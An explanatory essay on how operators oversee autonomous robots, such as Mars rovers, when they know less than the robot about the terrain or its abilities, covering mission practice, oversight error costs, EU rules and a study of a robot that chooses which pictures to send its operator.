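# Human oversight of autonomous robots when the operator has a poorer map and does not know what the robot can do

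## How a remote operator and an autonomous robot come to know different things

People send robots to places where it is too distant or dangerous for humans to work, such as the surface of Mars, the deep sea or a collapsed building. Some robots move only when a person steers them. Others are autonomous to some degree, which means that a person sets a goal and the robot's software works out the movements needed to reach it. NASA distinguishes automation, in which a machine runs commands prepared for it, from autonomy, in which a system directs itself towards its goals without outside control. The rovers on Mars do some of each, under the authority of people on Earth. The *operator* is the person who watches the robot from a distance and can stop or redirect it. On a Mars mission, a team of engineers and scientists fills this role.

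A *plan* is a sequence of actions for reaching the robot's goal, such as driving to a rock, drilling a sample and driving back. Planning software searches for a good sequence using a description of the terrain, the actions the robot can take, the time or energy each action takes, and the goal. This description is the *robot's model*, and a robot knows something only in the sense that its model contains the information. The *operator's model* covers the same things but is spread over maps, software and memory. The operator uses it to predict what the robot will do. When a plan differs from the prediction, the operator has to judge whether the robot has gone wrong or has better information.

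A *map gap* is a difference between the robot's and the operator's models of the surroundings. For example, the robot may have detected loose sand on a slope that the operator's map shows as firm. A *capability gap* is a difference between their models of what the robot can do, how well it can do it, and what resources that takes, as when the operator thinks a slope is too steep for a robot that can climb it easily. The two gaps need different remedies, because a new image of the slope may close a map gap but can't show how steep a slope the robot can climb.

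### Delay, bandwidth and local sensing

A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the positions of the planets (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Even if an operator reacts instantly to a hazard in a new picture, the command therefore reaches the rover 8 to 48 minutes after the camera took the picture. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* that a delay or blackout can make an answer from the ground arrive too late. In the arrangement they describe, operators propose and approve tasks, while software on the robot carries them out and handles the fast reactions.

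Even when the delay is short, the link's bandwidth (the amount of data it carries per second) limits how much of the robot's sensor data the operator sees. For Resource Prospector, a rover design for the Moon's polar regions, NASA's engineers planned for a signal delay of only 10 seconds each way, short enough for people to drive interactively, but all the mission's measurements and images had to fit into 236 kilobits per second. The richer data available on board is one of NASA's reasons for letting a robot make decisions itself.

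A robot also learns some facts about the ground only by driving on it. A stereo camera measures the shape of the terrain, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that shape alone is not enough to predict how far the wheels will slip or how much the soil will give way. NASA's Perseverance rover estimates slip as it drives by comparing successive images to measure how far it has really moved, a technique called visual odometry.

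In autumn 2024, that difference between looking and driving delayed the mission by several weeks. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, chose a route up the crater rim called Summerland Trail. The team expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate, 15 to 20 degrees at the start, and the ground looked like terrain that Mars rovers had crossed before. But the soil was far looser, the wheels found little grip, and many drives ended early with a fault. Rover planners then noticed exposed rocks on the northern side of the hill and guessed that it might be less slippery. The rover reached it by driving across the slope and backwards. Neither the team nor the rover's navigation software had foreseen the slip, so a robot on the spot has the better map only of ground that it has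 sensed or touched.

Operators also have information that the robot lacks. They have orbital images of terrain beyond the rover's view, and they know why the scientists want one rock more than another. They can pass some of this on. In December 2025 the Perseverance team sent the rover an orbital map with a resolution of 50 centimetres, and in February 2026 the rover matched its own images against that map to correct its position estimate.

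Either the operator or the robot can have the better map, and people can even know more about the robot's abilities than is built into its software. Perseverance landed with a rule against driving autonomously on tilts above 16 degrees, which engineers had based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. For two months in spring 2024, this limit and dense rocks together ruled out autonomous driving. Engineers later used simulations to justify relaxing such limits. In late 2024, the rover crossed a stretch so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and its fault protection halted two drives. For the next drive, the planners switched that protection off and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the mechanical design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for that distance without progress.

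### What operators see and what the rover decides

Before each drive, the operators make their model match the rover's situation as closely as the data allow. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) describe the routine in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*. Scientists set milestones for two to three months and outline the next three to five sols, or Martian days. The team bases the exact plan, which often covers a single sol, on the latest data from the rover. Scientists choose observations, engineers simulate them to see which are feasible, and the team turns the result into commands.

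Mars rover drivers build a three-dimensional copy of the terrain from the rover's navigation images and may simulate a complicated manoeuvre up to 20 times, according to Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* (2021). They sometimes also test it with a full-scale model of the rover in a yard of dirt and rocks. Their copy of the terrain is detailed, but it includes nothing newer than the last image they received.

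From there, how much the rover decides for itself depends on the driving mode. In the standard autonomous mode, it maps the terrain with its stereo cameras, steers around obstacles and stays out of keep-out zones marked by people. In a guarded mode, it assesses the terrain in the same way but stops at obstacles. In an unguarded mode, it follows the path sent from Earth without using its own analysis of the terrain. Maimone and colleagues put the autonomous share of all driving at over 90 per cent, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) gives about the same figure. But the breakdown by mode shows that, of the roughly 42 kilometres driven up to December 2025, only 75 per cent was in the standard autonomous mode and 23 per cent was unguarded.

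Rovers still need help from Earth when they get into trouble. When the older rover Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, people needed 39 sols of analysis and commanding to free it, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* describes such recoveries as beyond present onboard autonomy.

Perseverance also now does much of its own scheduling. During its first two years on Mars, the ground team fixed the time of every activity in advance. Operators found durations and temperatures hard to predict, so they overestimated and added margins that left time and energy unused (JPL, 2024). Since 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule to actual conditions and activity durations (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). By December 2025 it had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI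 on Mars*). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 per cent.

But the planner created a new capability gap. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced operators expected the planner to minimise heating or time awake, and were surprised when it did not. It starts about nine in ten activities as early as operators allow, even when that wastes energy. The developers had also built in workarounds for the limits of the heating software and hardware. Users cannot see these workarounds, which reduce the safety margins, sometimes below zero, so the rover occasionally appears to break the laws of physics. Part of the remedy was to teach operators how the planner behaves.

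The team also stopped trying to simulate every possible course of a sol. It now simulates the most likely one and responds to problems that actually occur. This works because the operators limit the rover's choices. The rover may shift or reorder activities, but it will not drill in place of a planned drive. A mission that allowed its robot wider choices would be somewhat less predictable.

In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had a poorer view of the terrain from Earth than the rover did. It covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, the fixed points at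 which the rover starts on new instructions. Engineers then tested the commands on a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars.

JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude had not seen the images taken at ground level. Those images gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and they adjusted the route there. People with the better map thus corrected a plan drawn from a coarser one. The digital twin tests a route only against the terrain data that engineers have loaded into it, so it could not have replaced the drivers' check unless those data included the ripples.

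### Guiding a rover without current knowledge of it

All these procedures try to keep the operator's model up to date. In a 2018 JPL prototype, Gaines, Russino and colleagues instead accepted that the operator would often lack current knowledge of the rover and its surroundings, and looked for a kind of guidance that would still work (*Self-Reliant Rover Design for Increasing Mission Productivity*).

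Their answer is "campaign intent", a set of goals and the relations among them. Scientists can ask for several examples of a type of rock, with each further example worth less than the last. They can also ask for a measurement to be repeated at set times or as the rover progresses, such as a survey every 50 metres. In one example, the rover had to reach a distant target, measure the haze in the atmosphere every three hours and survey its surroundings every 75 metres. The planner broke up the long drive to fit in the other tasks.

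The software finds such a schedule by extending partial plans one action at a time. It discards any partial plan whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst predicted outcome of another. A complete search finds the plan that best fits the scientists' stated preferences, but the rover can also stop early and use the best plan found so far.

The prototype also gives the rover more information. Its navigation software classifies the ground as sand, soil or flagstone and estimates the slip for each at a given slope, so the rover can avoid sand that looks safe from its shape alone. Another component locates faults by comparing commands and sensor readings with a simplified physical model. Gaines and colleagues wanted this because rovers often stop even routine drives for harmless reasons, such as slower progress than expected, and then wait for people to analyse the data.

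An operator can guide the rover without the latest map, but checking its plan is harder. The plan now depends on what the rover has sensed since the last contact and on how long it searched, and an operator without that information cannot work out in advance what a sensible plan would look like. The design also depends on operators being able to state what they want. Chan and colleagues interviewed ten people from the Curiosity and Perseverance missions and found this difficult even among humans, because intentions took shape gradually over many exchanges between scientists and engineers. Ten interviews are a small sample, but the finding is directly relevant to any robot that must act on written intent.

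### Missing common ground in the Atacama

Stubbs (2008), in *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, studied in the field whether more autonomy makes such misunderstandings rarer. In the Life in the Atacama project, a robot called Zoë looked for signs of life in the Chilean desert. A science team planned its work from the data the robot sent back, and an engineering team looked after the robot. Observers followed both teams in 2004 and 2005, as the robot operated at different levels of autonomy, and sorted the problems they saw.

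Most of the errors and miscommunications came from a lack of common ground, the knowledge that partners share and can count on each other to have. This stayed true as the robot became more autonomous. In the field notes, an engineer carrying out the scientists' plan says, "For some reason, they want another [panorama], so that's what I'll do now." One project cannot establish a general rule, but this one suggests that making a robot more capable will not by itself end misunderstandings with its users.

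Stubbs traces the problem to a cycle in which users write a plan, the robot executes it and sends back data, and users write the next plan. Users need a detailed picture of the robot to write good plans, but the data may not be enough to build one. The robot lacks the users' expertise, so it cannot ensure that its response to an unexpected event serves their goals.

Because communicating with a distant robot is slow and expensive, Stubbs gave users a local "robot proxy", a program that models the robot's capabilities and the user's goals. The user works out a plan with the proxy in real time, and the proxy checks the plan before it goes to the robot. In a user study with a simulated robot, participants with the proxy worked more efficiently, collected better data and had more accurate information about the robot's state and surroundings than participants without it. A proxy is well suited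 to helping users who don't know what the robot can do, because the robot's size, instruments and commands are known beforehand, but it cannot provide information about the terrain that the robot has not yet sent.

### A rover, two samples and two routes

An example with invented numbers shows how both gaps can make a good plan look bad. A rover must bring two samples from one site back to its base. It can take a direct route or go round by a ridge, and each one-way trip counts as one crossing.

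The operator's map gives 20 minutes per crossing on the direct route and 45 by the ridge. The rover has since found sand on the direct route, which raises that crossing to 60 minutes, while the ridge still takes 45. This difference between what the operator and the rover know about the terrain is the map gap. The capability gap is that the rover can carry two samples at once, but the operator believes it can carry only one. The operator also doesn't know that the rover's camera has been recalibrated, but this doesn't affect the plan because it changes neither travel times nor how much the rover can carry.

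| Way of fetching both samples | Operator's model | Rover's model |
|---|---|---|
| Four crossings, direct route | 80 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Four crossings by the ridge | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Two crossings, direct route | impossible | 120 minutes |
| Two crossings by the ridge | impossible | 90 minutes |

The operator expects four direct crossings, which would take 80 minutes. The rover plans a single return trip by the ridge, which takes 90. If the rover is right about both the sand and how much it can carry, its plan is the fastest way to do the job. To the operator, the plan looks 10 minutes too long and follows a route that takes more than twice as long per crossing. It also looks certain to leave half the job undone, because the operator believes the rover can carry only one sample. If the rover had set out on four direct crossings instead, the operator would have seen nothing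 wrong, and the job would have taken four hours.

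## What makes an operator's oversight accurate

An operator makes a *false stop* by halting a good plan, such as the rover's 90-minute trip by the ridge, and a *miss* by letting a harmful plan go ahead, such as the four direct crossings. Harm here includes wasted time and energy as well as damage. Oversight is accurate when the operator makes few errors of either kind, with each error weighted by how serious it is.

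Judging an operator therefore requires knowing what share of harmful plans the operator stops, what share of good plans the operator stops, and how serious each kind of error is. Both shares are needed because an operator could catch every harmful plan by stopping everything, or avoid every false stop by stopping nothing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is going wrong. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two cases apart from how readily they react. An operator who only becomes more cautious will stop more good plans as well as more harmful ones, whereas better information can let the same operator stop more harmful plans and fewer good ones.

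### The cost of a hundred surprising plans

Suppose 100 of a robot's plans differ from what the operator expected, and 10 of them are harmful. Stopping any plan loses 50 points, because the robot waits while people work out what to do. Letting a harmful plan run loses 1,000 points, and letting a good plan run loses none.

| What the operator does | Harmful plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Total cost |
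|---|---|---|---|
| Stops nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10,000 |
| Stops half the harmful plans and no good ones | 5 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 5,250 |
| Stops everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 5,000 |
| Stops most harmful plans and some good ones | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 3,300 |
| Stops exactly the harmful plans | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 500 |

Stopping a harmful plan prevents a loss of 1,000 points but loses 50 for the stop, a net gain of 950. Stopping a good plan loses 50 points. For 10 harmful plans and 90 good ones, the total loss is 10,000 − 9,500*h* + 4,500*f*, where *h* is the share of harmful plans stopped and *f* is the share of good plans stopped.

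The operator in the second row makes the right decision about 95 plans out of 100 but still loses more than one who stops every plan and is right about only 10, because one miss is as bad as 19 false stops. The percentage of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of oversight when one kind of error is so much worse than the other.

An operator who can't tell harmful plans from harmless ones at all has to treat them all alike. Stopping a plan loses 50 points and letting a harmful one run loses 1,000, so stopping is better when the chance of harm is above 5 per cent. Here the chance is 10 per cent, so it is better to stop every plan. If only 2 of the 100 plans were harmful, stopping everything would lose 5,000 points and stopping nothing would lose 2,000. The right default therefore depends on how often the robot is wrong, which an operator with a mistaken idea of its abilities will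 have trouble estimating.

Perfect discrimination loses 4,500 fewer points than stopping everything, so the robot's messages about these plans, individually or together, can be worth at most that much.

In practice, misses are easier to count than false stops. A miss often leads to damage or delay that people notice. After a false stop, nobody sees how the plan would have turned out unless engineers later reconstruct it in a simulation. An operator may therefore stop far too many good plans for a long time without finding out.

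### Why surprise is a weak signal

Operators usually question a plan because it differs from the one they predicted. If the operator's model were completely right, only a robot error could produce a plan worse than the predicted one, so surprise would be good evidence of trouble. When the operator's model is wrong, the robot's better information also causes surprises, as with the ridge plan. The operator can then tell from a surprise that the two models differ, but not which one is wrong.

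The same difficulty arises beyond robots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people monitoring a system while it acts need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

Operators who rely on surprise to catch bad plans can also miss a harmful one, because a plan that fits their wrong map, such as the four direct crossings, won't surprise them. That plan could come from a fault in the planner, or from a rover that has not yet reached the sand and still uses the same 20-minute estimate as the operator. Comparing the operator's model with the rover's won't reveal a mistake that both contain, as both did at Summerland Trail.

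Suppose there are also 900 plans that match the operator's prediction, 10 of them harmful. An operator who sorts the 100 surprising plans perfectly now loses 10,500 points, 10,000 of them from expected plans that nobody questioned. Stopping the 900 expected plans as well would prevent those 10,000 points of harm but lose 45,000 points. In this example, surprise still helps the operator find harmful plans, since a surprising plan is nine times as likely to be harmful as an expected one, but half the harmful plans are not surprising.

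### People watching automated vehicles

Experimenters can count both kinds of error because they decide in advance which situations need help. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch three to nine simulated automated vehicles at once. The vehicles regularly stopped, and participants had to identify the stuck ones and assign them to another person. Each vehicle had a video feed, a timer showing how long it had been stopped, a text message giving the reason, and a coloured border. After 10 seconds the border normally turned amber, which meant that the stop was probably temporary.

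At the end of each 15-minute trial, the researchers left out the amber alert border for one long stop. Participants intervened more often without the border, both in situations designed to call for help and in harmless ones, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. The alert seems to have made people less ready to intervene but no better at telling the two situations apart. This interpretation is tentative because the alert was left out only in a vehicle's last event of the trial, and participants may have taken its absence for a fault.

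Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, whether or not it needed help (the correlation was 0.83). Over half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see how the boarding was going, so a surprisingly long stop could mislead them. One explained that, as time passed without news, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction.

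The vehicle's text message had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when the message requested it and held back 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. People who follow a machine's messages this closely will be about as accurate as the messages.

### Awareness, trust, satisfaction and authority

Researchers and designers often aim for other qualities in an operator, but an operator can have a high degree of any of them and still make poor decisions. One is *situation awareness*, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley described in 1995 as having three levels. Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, summarise them as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means for the task, and predicting how the situation will soon develop.

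Suppose the rover's operator sees it turn towards the ridge, understands that there is sand on the direct route, and correctly predicts a 90-minute trip. That operator is fully aware of the situation but will still stop the best available plan if the team's rule is to halt any departure from the approved route. An operator can also know the terrain very well without knowing what the rover can do, and the single return trip will then still look like a mistake.

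*Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, cites findings that situation awareness tends to fall as a robot becomes more autonomous. It also cites studies in space settings in which deliberately lowering a robot's autonomy raised awareness. But if more decisions then pass to an operator whose map is poorer than the robot's, those decisions could get worse even as awareness improves.

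Trust is also only loosely related to accuracy. An operator who trusts the robot completely lets all 100 surprising plans run and loses 10,000 points, while one who distrusts it completely stops them all and loses 5,000. If 2 of the plans were harmful instead of 10, the trusting operator would lose less. Trust helps only if it is higher for good plans than for harmful ones, and high trust may also lead the operator to monitor the robot less. Unwarranted reliance can make even a skilled person less accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

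Operators can also be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them decide. If the rover reports that it chose the ridge after its camera was recalibrated, the operator may feel well informed without having learned about the sand or the second sample. An explanation of the bad plan, such as "Four crossings by the shortest route, both samples delivered", could be even more satisfying because it agrees with everything the operator believes. Yet that plan would take four hours.

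The authority to stop a robot gives the operator power over the outcome but not the knowledge to use it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to affect events, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. In the table, one operator loses 5,000 points and another loses 500, although both have the same stop button.

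An abort button can increase risk. Smith and colleagues interviewed five space robotics professionals, each from a different company. One said that, to increase trust in its system, a company had let people abort operations, although an abort at the wrong time "could actually put the whole scenario at higher risk". Another asks, when designing a system, whether the human or the machine will have more information in a given situation, and whether an intervention would leave the machine unable to continue on its own. Five interviews can't show how common such choices are, but they show that authority and trust can increase while safety declines.

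*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether human oversight improves decisions. It also notes the irony that designers often build systems to outperform people and then assign people to catch the systems' mistakes. The same irony applies when a robot is better informed than its operator.

### What European law asks operators to know

Two European Union laws set out what an operator in this position should be able to know and do. They regulate products on the EU market, so they matter for autonomous machines on Earth but don't govern a NASA rover.

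The first is the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
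- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a safe state.

The first of these requirements almost directly addresses the problem of an operator who does not know what the robot can do. The adopted version requires overseers to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations. The 2021 proposal was stricter, and *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes its requirement that overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations.

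These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products.

The amending law also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the article to the EU's separate law on machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

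That separate law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It already contains rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can ensure their own essential safety functions in their working area without constant human involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and give limited orders. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive.

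The regulation calls this person the supervisor and allows them only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to do these things only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. The information they receive must give "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.

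These rules deal mainly with the operator's poorer map. When sensor data control a machine's safety functions, the manufacturer describes the machine's capabilities and limitations in the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities. The rules on the supervisory function don't require the supervisor to understand those capabilities and limitations, although the coming additions may change that.

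Neither law defines an acceptable rate of misses or false stops, or a way to weigh one against the other. Article 14 is meant to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it includes a warning about relying on a system too much but none about distrusting it without reason. An operator who stopped every surprising plan could serve that aim while losing most of the robot's useful work.

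The machinery regulation doesn't specify how recent or detailed a view must be to count as complete and accurate. It requires a machine to alert the supervisor to unforeseen situations, but doesn't specify how the machine should recognise one that its own model doesn't include.

Article 14 also does not include a test of whether an operator has understood the system, so it does not answer the question in the title of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Technical standards could provide a test, but the amending law cites delays in preparing them as a reason for the postponement. That law also changed the AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge so that companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

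## Correcting the operator's map

A robot with a fast link could send everything it sees, and the operator could use that to keep the map up to date. On a slow link, the robot or its designers have to choose what to send. The robot can follow a fixed rule, wait for the operator to ask, or predict what the operator would learn from each possible message. In *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built and tested a robot that makes such predictions.

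### A maze with two maps

CoNav-Maze is a simulated grid in which each cell is a wall or open floor. The robot always knows its own position and correctly sees the cells within a fixed distance. The operator has a map of the whole maze, but it is out of date and some of its walls are wrong. Together they have to get the robot to a set of goal locations as efficiently as possible. The operator draws a suggested path. At each step, the robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or sends a picture from one of eight evenly spaced camera angles.

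The operator can correct the map using the robot's pictures and movements. A picture may show an opening where the map has a wall, and if the robot drives through a supposed wall, that cell must be open. With the corrected map, the operator can draw a better path. In this setting, the operator has a poorer map than the robot but knows how the robot moves.

### Predicting how people edit a map

To choose a useful picture, the robot needs an estimate of what the operator will do with it. Chen and colleagues recruited over 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each three random mazes with faulty maps to correct. Participants pressed a button to make the robot drive on, and after each drive it sent a picture from a random angle. For this task the robot had both the true layout and the participant's map, and it favoured areas where the map was wrong.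 Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. *IG-MCTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a short later paper on the same project, reports that the resulting data set contains 113 mapping episodes.

The researchers used these data to train a convolutional neural network, a program that looks for the same local patterns everywhere on a grid. The network takes as input the operator's current map, the robot's path since the last picture, and the cells visible in the new picture. For every cell, it estimates the probability that the operator will add a wall there and the probability that they will remove one.

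The researchers compared the network with a psychometric function, a standard curve in perception research that relates the strength of a signal to the chance that a person notices it. In their version, the signal weakened with distance from the robot, and cells that were already correct on the map gave no signal. The curve treated each cell separately, so it could not use the surrounding layout. In one test picture of a hallway, a participant added a distant wall but overlooked a nearby one, probably because the distant wall was in the centre of the picture and lined up with a wall already on the map. The network predicted this edit, but the curve gave it a low probability.

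On the test data, the network's average prediction error was 0.014, against 0.091 for the curve. This measure, binary cross-entropy, penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Fitting the curve directly to the test data reduced its error only to 0.090.

The network's advantage is much smaller on the second score, which divides the number of cells that both the model and the person edited by the number that at least one of them edited. The network scored 0.352 and the curve 0.335. If a person and a model each edited ten cells, either score would mean that they had about five in common. Since the network is only slightly better at picking out the cells that people edit, much of its lower prediction error may come from the many cells that nobody edits, where it can confidently and correctly predict no change.

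### How the robot chooses between moving and sending

The robot looks for the actions with the highest expected total of

γ*ᵗ* × (task reward + number of map cells the operator changes),

added up over future steps *t*. The factor γ is 0.99, so a reward counts about 1 per cent less for each step of delay. The task reward consists of a bonus for reaching a goal for the first time, a loss of one point for every other step, and penalties for leaving the operator's suggested path and for revisiting cells.

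The network supplies the second term. If a picture has a 0.8 chance of making the operator add one wall and a 0.3 chance of making the operator remove another, its reward is the expected number of changes, 1.1. Sending the picture also subtracts 10 points, plus one for each cell of the suggested path that the robot has not yet reached. This penalty compensates for a shortcut in the search, described below, that would otherwise favour short paths. It does not measure how useful the message is for the operator's next decision.

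The robot can't work through every possible future, so it samples them with Monte Carlo tree search. Chen and colleagues call their version Information Gain Monte Carlo Tree Search, or IG-MCTS. It builds a tree in which each point records a possible path of the robot and the operator's predicted map. For each decision, it runs 100 rounds of four steps:

1. The search selects a branch by following the actions with the highest average score plus a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried. The bonus is √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of visits to the current point and *n* the number of visits to the next one.
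2. It expands the tree with an action that it has not yet tried there. A move extends the robot's path, while a picture updates the operator's predicted map. If the move leads into a cell the robot has not seen, the search assumes a 50 per cent chance of a wall.
3. It continues with random actions until the simulated robot reaches a goal or sends a picture, and adds up the rewards. Stopping at the first picture is the shortcut that makes the extra charge necessary.
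4. It passes the score back to the earlier points on the branch. For a move that may fail, it mixes the score found beyond the move with the average score at the point before it.

Suppose the score beyond an unseen cell is 20, the average at the point before it is 8, and the move loses one point. The search then scores the move at −1 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8), or about 12.9. After 100 rounds, the robot takes the action the search tried most often.

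In the user study, this produced some sensible behaviour. When one operator's path led past an opening missing from the map, the robot stopped at the entrance, turned and sent a picture of the opening before going on. It often pointed its camera at a corner so that one picture showed two walls. When the operator's path stopped short of a goal that the robot could see, it drove on to the goal.

### The test with ten operators

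Ten graduate students each tried three ways of working with the robot, in random order and with an eye tracker on. In teleoperation, they steered with the arrow keys. In instruction-following, they drew a path, and the robot followed it until it finished or met an obstacle. Both methods gave them a continuous stream of pictures. With IG-MCTS, they also drew paths, but the robot chose when to send a picture and could depart from the path. Each student used the same two mazes with all three methods, rotated to make them harder to recognise.

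| Average ± standard deviation | Teleoperation | Instruction-following | IG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent (MB) | 86.69 ± 32.11 | 75.94 ± 3.97 | 2.25 ± 0.60 |
| Robot steps | 481.6 ± 178.4 | 421.9 ± 22.1 | 407.1 ± 107.8 |
| Times the operator gave guidance | not applicable | 13.4 ± 4.3 | 11.5 ± 3.3 |
| Mapping accuracy (%) | 18.8 ± 22.0 | 42.5 ± 7.9 | 49.3 ± 12.7 |
| Gaze shifts between camera view and map, per minute | 45.7 ± 11.5 | 35.2 ± 6.8 | 33.3 ± 7.4 |

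IG-MCTS cut the data by about 97 per cent. At the assumed 180 kilobytes per picture, it sent 12 or 13 pictures, about one every 33 steps, while the other two methods sent one at every step. Any robot that rarely sent pictures would have cut the data by a similar amount. An instruction-following robot that sent one picture each time it needed a new path would have sent about 13, unless operators with fewer pictures had needed to step in more often. The study did not include such a robot, so its results don't show how much the careful choice of pictures helped.

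Operators using IG-MCTS needed the fewest robot steps, but only 15 fewer than with instruction-following, and individual results varied by far more than that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for these differences to be statistically significant. They measured task time in robot steps, which excludes the time operators spent studying pictures and drawing paths. Mapping accuracy was also highest with IG-MCTS but still averaged below 50 per cent. Teleoperators' mapping accuracy may have been so low because they could steer by the camera view and had little need to correct the map.

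The eye tracker recorded pupil size, blinking and gaze shifts as indirect signs of mental effort. When people think harder, their pupils tend to widen and they blink less. The students had the smallest pupils and blinked most often with IG-MCTS, and had the widest pupils and blinked least often with teleoperation. Gaze shifts also fell from teleoperation to IG-MCTS, but most of that drop had already appeared with instruction-following. Fewer shifts need not mean less effort, because an operator has little reason to keep checking a camera view that rarely changes.

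The 2026 paper reports similar results with 14 participants. Neither version tests oversight directly, because operators suggested paths and never had to decide whether to stop a harmful plan. An operator with a more accurate map should stop fewer safe plans and miss fewer harmful ones, but the experiments measured neither error.

### Why changing a map is not the same as correcting it

IG-MCTS assigns an information reward to any change in the operator's map, even a wrong one. In one test example, a participant saw a nearby wall, misjudged its distance and marked it in the wrong place. The network predicted this mistake. Chen and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one for a model of human perception. But when the search uses the same prediction to choose pictures, it counts the expected mistake as a gain.

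Three cells, A, B and C, are enough to show the problem. Only B is a wall, but the operator's map shows all three as open, so it contains one error.

| What the operator does after a picture | Cells changed | Errors afterwards | Map-change reward | Error-reduction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a wall at B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds a wall at C | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Adds walls at A and C | 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
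| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The map-change reward is the same for the first two pictures and higher for the third, even though the third leaves every cell wrong. The reward in the last column is the number of errors before the picture minus the number after it, so it is positive only for the picture that corrects the map.

The network's probabilities could be used with either reward. Suppose a picture makes the operator add one wall, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing B and a 40 per cent chance of choosing C. The expected map change is 1, while the expected error reduction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the picture is harder to read and the chances are 30 and 70 per cent, the expected map change is still 1, but the error reduction falls to −0.4.

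The map-change reward can also count the same cell repeatedly. If an operator adds a wall at C, removes it and adds it again, the changes generate three points, although the map ends up with one more error. Without discounting, the error-reduction reward always totals the number of errors at the start minus the number at the end, because the gains and losses in between cancel out.

The task reward does little to prevent this, because the search treats the current path as fixed and never simulates the worse one that a misled operator will probably suggest next. The flaw may have done little harm in the experiments, where the pictures were accurate and the operators were trying to draw a correct map, so most changes were likely to be corrections. Poor light, repetitive surroundings or a faulty camera would make that less certain.

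A designer who wants to reward a robot for reducing errors in the operator's map needs a reference map that shows which entries are wrong. CoNav-Maze has one, at least for the cells the robot has seen, because the simulation gives the robot accurate local observations. A real robot has only its own map, which may contain errors. If it were rewarded whenever the operator's map came to match its own, it would also be rewarded for passing on those errors.

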